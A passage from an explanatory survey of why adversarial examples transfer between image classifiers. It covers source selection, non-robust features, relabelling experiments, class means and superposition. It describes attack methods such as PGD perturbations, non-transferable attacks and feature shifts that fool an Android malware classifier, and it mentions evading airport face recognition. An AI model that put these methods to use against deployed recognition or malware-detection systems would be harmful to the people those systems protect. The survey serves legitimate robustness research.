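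Their data showed both source and target effects. One small transformer, PiT, was a good source against every target, while the convolutional network DPN68b was always a bad one, and ResNets were fairly easy targets. The choice of sources also mattered when attackers combined several. Against one target, three sources chosen using FiT scored 0.56, compared with 0.47 for 20 chosen at random.

### Predicting a single example

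FiT helps an attacker choose between sources, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular image will fool the target. Katzir and Elovici argue that nobody can reliably predict whether it will without knowing the target's parameters. They give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

They assumed the attacker had everything except the target's parameters. On CIFAR-10, they trained one VGG-19 as the source and 100 more as targets, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 images. On average, an adversarial image fooled 36% of the targets, and hardly any fooled all of them.

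They also trained a second source in the same way and ran matching attacks on both. The two sources gave the same outcome in 80% of cases, but in most of these both attacks failed. Excluding the shared failures reduced agreement to 27%. The source's random starting weights therefore affect which attacks succeed, even when architecture and training data are identical.

Their results also suggest that transfer is partly predictable, because adversarial versions of the same image had similar success rates. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation among versions of one image averaged 0.19, compared with 0.45 over all the adversarial images. In a similar experiment on MNIST, the figures were 0.02 and 0.18. Squaring these gives a rough estimate that the choice of image accounts for about four fifths of the variation on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on MNIST. TransQ makes use of such differences between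 images.

It is less clear how far such estimates carry over to another type of model. When Katzir and Elovici tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, the examples' success rates had a correlation of only 0.24 with their success rates on neural networks. Knowing which images are easy to attack on one type of model therefore doesn't help much in predicting which will be easy on a very different type.

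The attack they used also makes prediction unusually hard because its images lie very close to the source's decision boundary, where slight differences between models matter most. FiT's attacker has the further advantage of being able to query the target after choosing a direction and increase the perturbation until the attack works. An attacker with only one attempt can't do this, and even a good forecast of the transfer rate gives them only the probability that the attempt will succeed.

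## What the correlations say about shared features

Two models with aligned gradients respond similarly to certain small changes in an image, but the alignment doesn't explain why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the most influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary data contain many non-robust features, that any two models trained on the data will probably learn some of the same ones, and that a perturbation which reverses those shared features will therefore fool both models. Other researchers have traced transfer to the models' architecture, to the difference between the average images of two classes, or to how networks store many features in few dimensions. A high similarity score is compatible with all of these explanations, so choosing between them requires a different kind of experiment.

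### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes coded $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make it as low as possible:

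$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make this average negative.

They also analyse a simple case in which both classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is then $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu)$, and its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The classifier therefore gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little, even if the class means are close together along them.

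Suppose, for example, that inputs have two independent features. The first averages $\pm 1$ in the two classes with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages $\pm 0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better predictor, and the classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 40. Starting from one class's mean, an attacker can cross the boundary with a step of about 0.12, almost entirely in the second feature. Crossing it by moving straight towards the other class's mean would take a step of about 1.

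Two models trained on separate samples of these data would learn nearly the same weights, so their gradients would align and attacks would transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training moves the learned covariance towards the identity matrix. In this example, that turns the gradient towards the line between the class means. The cosine between that line and the gradient of an ordinarily trained model is only 0.12. A similar rotation in image classifiers would help explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no alignment between ordinary and robust models.

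### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could teach a network the right labels:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They perturbed every training image to make this model give it the next label in the list of classes, so that cats became "deer", for instance. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5, a root mean square change of about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255.
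3. They gave each perturbed image its new label. To a person, every image in the set looks mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

The new network gave 43.7% of test images the correct label and 16.2% the shifted one. A network that learned from what people can see would have called cats "deer" and got almost every test image wrong. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, accuracy was 64.4%.

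Ilyas and colleagues also tried choosing each new label at random, which gave higher accuracies of 63.3% and 87.9%. These results are weaker evidence, because an attack can add a small amount of a robust feature to an image, and with random labels nothing counteracts it. Gabriel Goh showed that a network can learn a little from this leakage. Replying to Goh in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) stress that with shifted labels, the robust features consistently point to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also made the shifted set with a robust model, whose predictions such small perturbations rarely change. The network trained on that set gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

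They then trained five architectures on the shifted set made with the ordinary ResNet-50. The more accurate an architecture became on clean images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. The same was true of targeted attacks, which counted as successful only when the network gave the chosen label.

### What the relabelled images leave open

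New networks that learned from the adversarial perturbations could classify ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the label. This is better evidence for shared features than a similarity score. A high gradient cosine shows that two models are sensitive to the same direction, but that direction might have no connection to the labels in ordinary data.

The comparison between architectures is much weaker. With five architectures, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. All the attacks also came from one source, the ResNet-50, so the experiment can't distinguish an architecture that matches it from one that is easy to fool in general. An architecture that responds strongly to faint patterns would probably learn more from the relabelled images and also be more vulnerable to attacks from any source.

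A network that learns from a pattern when it is the best one available may not rely on that pattern after ordinary training. Results from the shifted set partly address this objection, because the networks could have learned the shifted labels from the images' visible content but mostly didn't.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offers another explanation for the accuracy on clean images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, labelled the training images with its predictions, and kept the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels contain information about the model that produced them, so a new network can partly reconstruct that model. He also used a model trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing.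 A new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of digits.

Wallace is right that a network can learn from a model's errors without perturbations, but his labels depend on what the images look like. If the first model calls a horse on grass a "frog", the new network can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. In the shifted set of Ilyas and colleagues, every cat gets the label "deer", however much or little it looks like one, so without the perturbations a new network would learn only the shift. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their experiment transfers features from one model to another, but reply that the new network could be accurate only if those features were useful in ordinary data.

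### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to make adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more with different starting weights. Each step of his attack moves the image to lower two losses at once:

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

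The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the wrong label $t$, and the sum keeps the other ten networks $f_i$ on the correct label $y$. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5.

| Attack used | Fools $f$ | Transfers to new network | Correct label after relabelled training | Shifted label after relabelled training |
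|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples come from features of the data and others from "bugs", peculiarities of a single trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had never denied that such bugs exist. Engstrom and colleagues say the result supports their explanation, since the perturbations that didn't transfer also taught the new network nothing useful. They report that Nakkiran's dataset falls on the trend line from the experiment with five architectures. Nakkiran's result is also evidence against the idea that any set of images labelled consistently with a model is enough to reconstruct that model.

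But besides removing useful features, Nakkiran's attack may strengthen the non-robust features of the correct class, because it requires ten networks to keep predicting the correct label. Both the visible content and the non-robust features of the relabelled images would then point to the original class, and a network trained on them would learn the shift in labels. Its failure on ordinary images therefore doesn't prove that the perturbations contain no useful features.

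The PGD rows also qualify the claim that networks prefer non-robust features. With the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite with their smaller $\ell_2$ budget. The features a network learns from the relabelled images depend on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black (−1) or all white (1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on nearly every test image. Overfitting can therefore make a model vulnerable by itself, though we can't tell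 from this result whether two overfitted models would share adversarial examples.

He avoids the formal definition of a non-robust feature because he thinks it fits every dataset. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same value on all ordinary data and differs only on other inputs. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ posed the same problem for CKA. The relabelling experiment is more informative than the definition because it tests whether a model can learn anything about ordinary images from the perturbation itself.

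### Shared architecture and training

Many functions fit the same training data, and architecture and training procedure influence which one a network learns. Networks in the same family might therefore share adversarial examples because they process pixels in similar ways, even if the patterns they respond to are not especially useful. This explanation fits well with the finding that transfer clusters by family. Engstrom and colleagues also accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn some useful features.

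A network's vulnerability also depends on its training data. Ilyas and colleagues built another version of CIFAR-10 to contain mainly the features that a robust model uses. For each image, they took a random training image and adjusted it until the robust model's last internal layer represented the two almost identically, then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was 85.4% accurate on clean test images and 48.2% accurate under attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images produced a network that was only 4.5% accurate under the same attack. They found similar results when the new network had a different architecture from the robust model.

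Tramèr and colleagues showed how architecture can determine which features models share. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to distinguish threes from sevens. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.

They then altered two pixels near the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. Their product now predicted the label perfectly, but a linear model could not use it because neither pixel was informative by itself. Both models remained easy to attack, the linear one through the digit's shape and the quadratic one through the signs of the two pixels. Neither attack transferred, and fooling both models required combining the two perturbations.

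We should expect this result if transfer depends on which features the models use. It also rules out the simpler idea that any two accurate but vulnerable models trained on the same data will share adversarial examples. However, Tramèr and colleagues created the pixel pattern artificially, and they leave open whether a similar effect occurs in any real dataset.

### The difference between class means

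Some attacks transfer without a source model. Tramèr and colleagues calculated the average image of a three and of a seven, then shifted each test digit a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The table shows four models' accuracy before and after the shift.

| Model | Original digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
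| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

They prove that such a shift will fool a model on some inputs if two conditions hold. First, the model's final weights must point partly along the difference between the class means in its last internal representation. Second, the earlier layers must turn the shift in pixels into a shift along that difference. All four models met the first condition. The convolutional network did not meet the second, and it was the hardest to fool.

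The method also worked on Android malware. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of an app's 1,000 features reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

Class means are the simplest explanation for transfer between models that have little else in common. This explanation can be compatible with non-robust features, because an image's position along the line between two class means is itself a useful feature. The disagreement is over how much transfer this direction explains. It probably doesn't explain much for image classifiers, since the shift fooled the convolutional network on only about a quarter of the images, despite being large enough to leave a faint trace of the other digit in some of them. Similarly, moving between the means in the example with two normal distributions took eight times the distance of the best attack.

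### Features stored in overlapping directions

A network often has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, reads scores for 1,000 classes from a representation with 512 dimensions. It can do this by giving the features directions that are not perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, of length 1, and strength $a_i$, the network reads feature $j$ as

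$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, \mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them in a combination that never occurs in ordinary data.

Suppose a network has to store the evidence for four classes, $a_1$ to $a_4$, as two numbers. It stores $a_1 - a_3$ and $a_2 - a_4$, and uses these and their negatives as the class scores. An input with $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0.8$ and no evidence for the other classes gives $(1, 0.8)$, and the network correctly predicts class 1. If an attacker adds 0.3 to $a_3$, the numbers become $(0.7, 0.8)$ and the network predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence and the attacker added none for class 2.

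Another network that stores the classes in the same way would make the same mistake, but one that stores $a_1 - a_4$ and $a_2 - a_3$ would get $(1, 0.5)$ and still predict class 1. Interference can therefore explain transfer only if separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways, because correlations between features in the data influence the arrangement. They tested this on an artificial task, using linear networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes. They could recalculate the true class of each input after an attack, so they counted only inputs that the network actually misclassified. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share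 of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

They also used the arrangement of the features to calculate the best perturbation. PGD's perturbations had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with it, compared with about zero for random perturbations. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the best perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. The rise in transfer is also a case of gradient alignment. The study adds an explanation for the alignment that doesn't require every part of the perturbation to predict the new label.

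Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks on vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output have the structure they expected. They claim that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but accept that other causes exist.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones. But the robust networks often withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so it can't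 be the whole explanation.

The evidence from real image models is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and robust ResNet-18 networks. These autoencoders try to reconstruct a network's activations from a few active features at a time, and they did so more accurately for the robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary in fewer directions could also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. The experiments concern robustness, so they don't show that superposition causes transfer between image classifiers.

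Gorton and Lewis think superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, a new network should learn much less from the relabelled images when its features interfere differently. In the four-class example, a network with enough room to store every class separately would learn from the relabelled input that evidence for class 3 indicates class 2, which is false in ordinary data.

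### Small patterns inside larger ones

Robust and non-robust features may not be as separate as their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the non-robust features of ordinary networks respond to small patterns, which are usually entangled with larger, robust patterns that people can interpret more easily. For instance, a faint texture that indicates fur might normally occur with the visible outline of an animal.

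*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that robust classifiers were better sources of transferable adversarial examples than ordinary ones, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. This would make sense if the features that robust and ordinary models use are entangled, because changing a larger pattern to fool a robust model would also change the small patterns that various ordinary models have learned. If the two kinds of model used entirely different features, attacks on a robust model should have little effect on an ordinary one.

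The advantage has limits. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, strongly defended sources did much worse than ordinary ones against undefended models. Slightly robust models were the best sources in experiments by Springer and colleagues, but they may still use many of the small patterns. Their success as sources is therefore consistent with entanglement but doesn't prove it.

### What the wrong label reveals

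If two models share a pattern that predicts "deer", an attack that adds this pattern to an image should make both of them classify it as "deer". Nakkiran's PGD attacks transferred in this way between separately trained ResNet-18 networks. He counted a transfer as successful only if the second network also predicted the chosen label, which is a stricter test than counting any misclassification.

However, these networks had the same architecture and training data, so we can't tell from the result which of the two mattered. Class means could also produce matching labels, because shifting an image towards the average deer image makes "deer" more likely in any model that uses that direction. If interference is the cause, the labels should match only when the models' features overlap in the same way.

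When two models give different wrong labels, the result is harder to interpret. They may respond to the same texture but associate it with different classes, particularly when there are a thousand of them. The low targeted transfer between ImageNet models is therefore compatible with shared features, but it suggests that the models rarely use them in the same way.

### Do robust models all learn the same features?

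If models differ because of their non-robust features, removing those features might make the models more alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues proposed this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). They found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had very similar representations, as measured by CKA, while ordinary networks did not. They suggested that robust models for the same task learn similar representations whatever their architecture or starting weights.

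*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this claim on three datasets with four similarity measures, including CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. On ImageNet, representations became more similar on all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only nearest-neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness.

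They also compared models on inverted images. These resemble the matched images that Nanda and colleagues used for STIR, but they start from a real image of a different class instead of random pixels. An inverted image contains the features that one model uses, but not necessarily others that normally accompany them. For all three datasets, more robust models had more similar representations of these images, which is better evidence for shared features than similarity on ordinary photographs.

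On ordinary images, robust models agreed on the label less often than standard models did, and agreement fell as robustness increased. Among the most robust ImageNet models, three of the four similarity measures were higher for images on which the models disagreed than for images on which they agreed. The fourth, nearest-neighbour overlap, was lower by less than one neighbour out of ten. This suggests that the disagreements didn't arise because the models represented those images differently.

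Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. They replaced this layer in each robust model with a new linear layer and trained only that layer for 30 epochs. The new versions were less accurate and somewhat less robust, but their predictions agreed more than the originals' had, except for some pairs that included a ResNet-18. The robust models' representations therefore shared enough information to support similar predictions, but the original final layers used that information differently.

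Robust training also reduces accuracy, so agreement could have fallen without the robust models' errors becoming less alike. If the two 80% accurate models in the earlier example became 60% accurate and kept their error consistency of 0.56, they would both be right or both be wrong on 79% of images instead of 86%. Calculating error consistency for the models in the study would show how much of the change came from accuracy.

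A transfer test on the same models would be even more useful. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between robust ImageNet models at a higher normalised rate than between ordinary and robust ones. If the same holds for the models Klabunde and colleagues studied, agreement on clean inputs would be a misleading predictor of transfer, while similarity on inverted images would correctly indicate which kind of pair has more transfer.

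### Telling the explanations apart

The table gives the most natural interpretation of a high score under each explanation.

| Why attacks transfer | High gradient alignment | High CKA on clean images | High error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared non-robust features | Both models respond to the same fragile patterns | The models arrange images alike, perhaps using different patterns | The same patterns may mislead both models |
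| Architecture and training | The models process pixels alike | Similar layers produce similar representations | The models find the same images hard |
| Class means | Both gradients point partly between the means | Both models separate the classes in similar ways | Both misclassify images close to another class's mean |
| Superposition | Features overlap in similar ways | Features may overlap alike, but clean images barely test this | The same unusual combinations of features confuse both |

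Low scores are also hard to interpret. A low gradient cosine may mean that the models share few non-robust features, that they were trained differently, or that their features overlap differently. It would be evidence against the class-means explanation only if at least one model's gradient had little alignment with the line between the means. Low CKA may result from a harmless rescaling of the features, and low error consistency may result from a gap in accuracy, so neither rules out any of the explanations.

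Repeating the relabelling experiment with several sources would test the role of non-robust features more directly. With ten architectures, researchers would build one relabelled training set from each and train every architecture on every set, giving 100 networks. They would then subtract the source and target averages from both the transfer rates and the accuracies on clean images. If an architecture learned unusually well from the sources whose attacks fooled it unusually often, general vulnerability could not explain the connection. If gradient alignment predicted the remaining variation in both transfer rates and accuracies, it would be a good measure of shared non-robust features.

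Researchers could separate the effects of architecture and data by adding faint patterns that predict the label to copies of a dataset, with different patterns in each copy. Networks with the same architecture trained on different copies should share fewer adversarial examples than before if the patterns matter, and about as many if architecture is responsible. Error consistency on images without the patterns might hardly change in either case, which would make it a poor guide to the features that attacks use.

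The role of class means is easier to test. One can remove the part of each perturbation that points between the two relevant means, rescale the rest to the original length, and test the result on the target model again. If transfer barely falls, the means were not the cause. Removing the same direction from both models' gradients would show how much of their alignment came from it.

Testing superposition requires control over how features overlap. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, researchers could let the attacker change only the evidence for classes other than the correct one and the intended wrong one. The perturbation then contains no evidence for the intended wrong class, so if it transfers between networks that arrange features similarly but not between networks that arrange them differently, interference must be responsible. Measuring CKA on both ordinary inputs and inputs with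 many weakly active features would show whether it can detect the overlaps that matter to an attacker.
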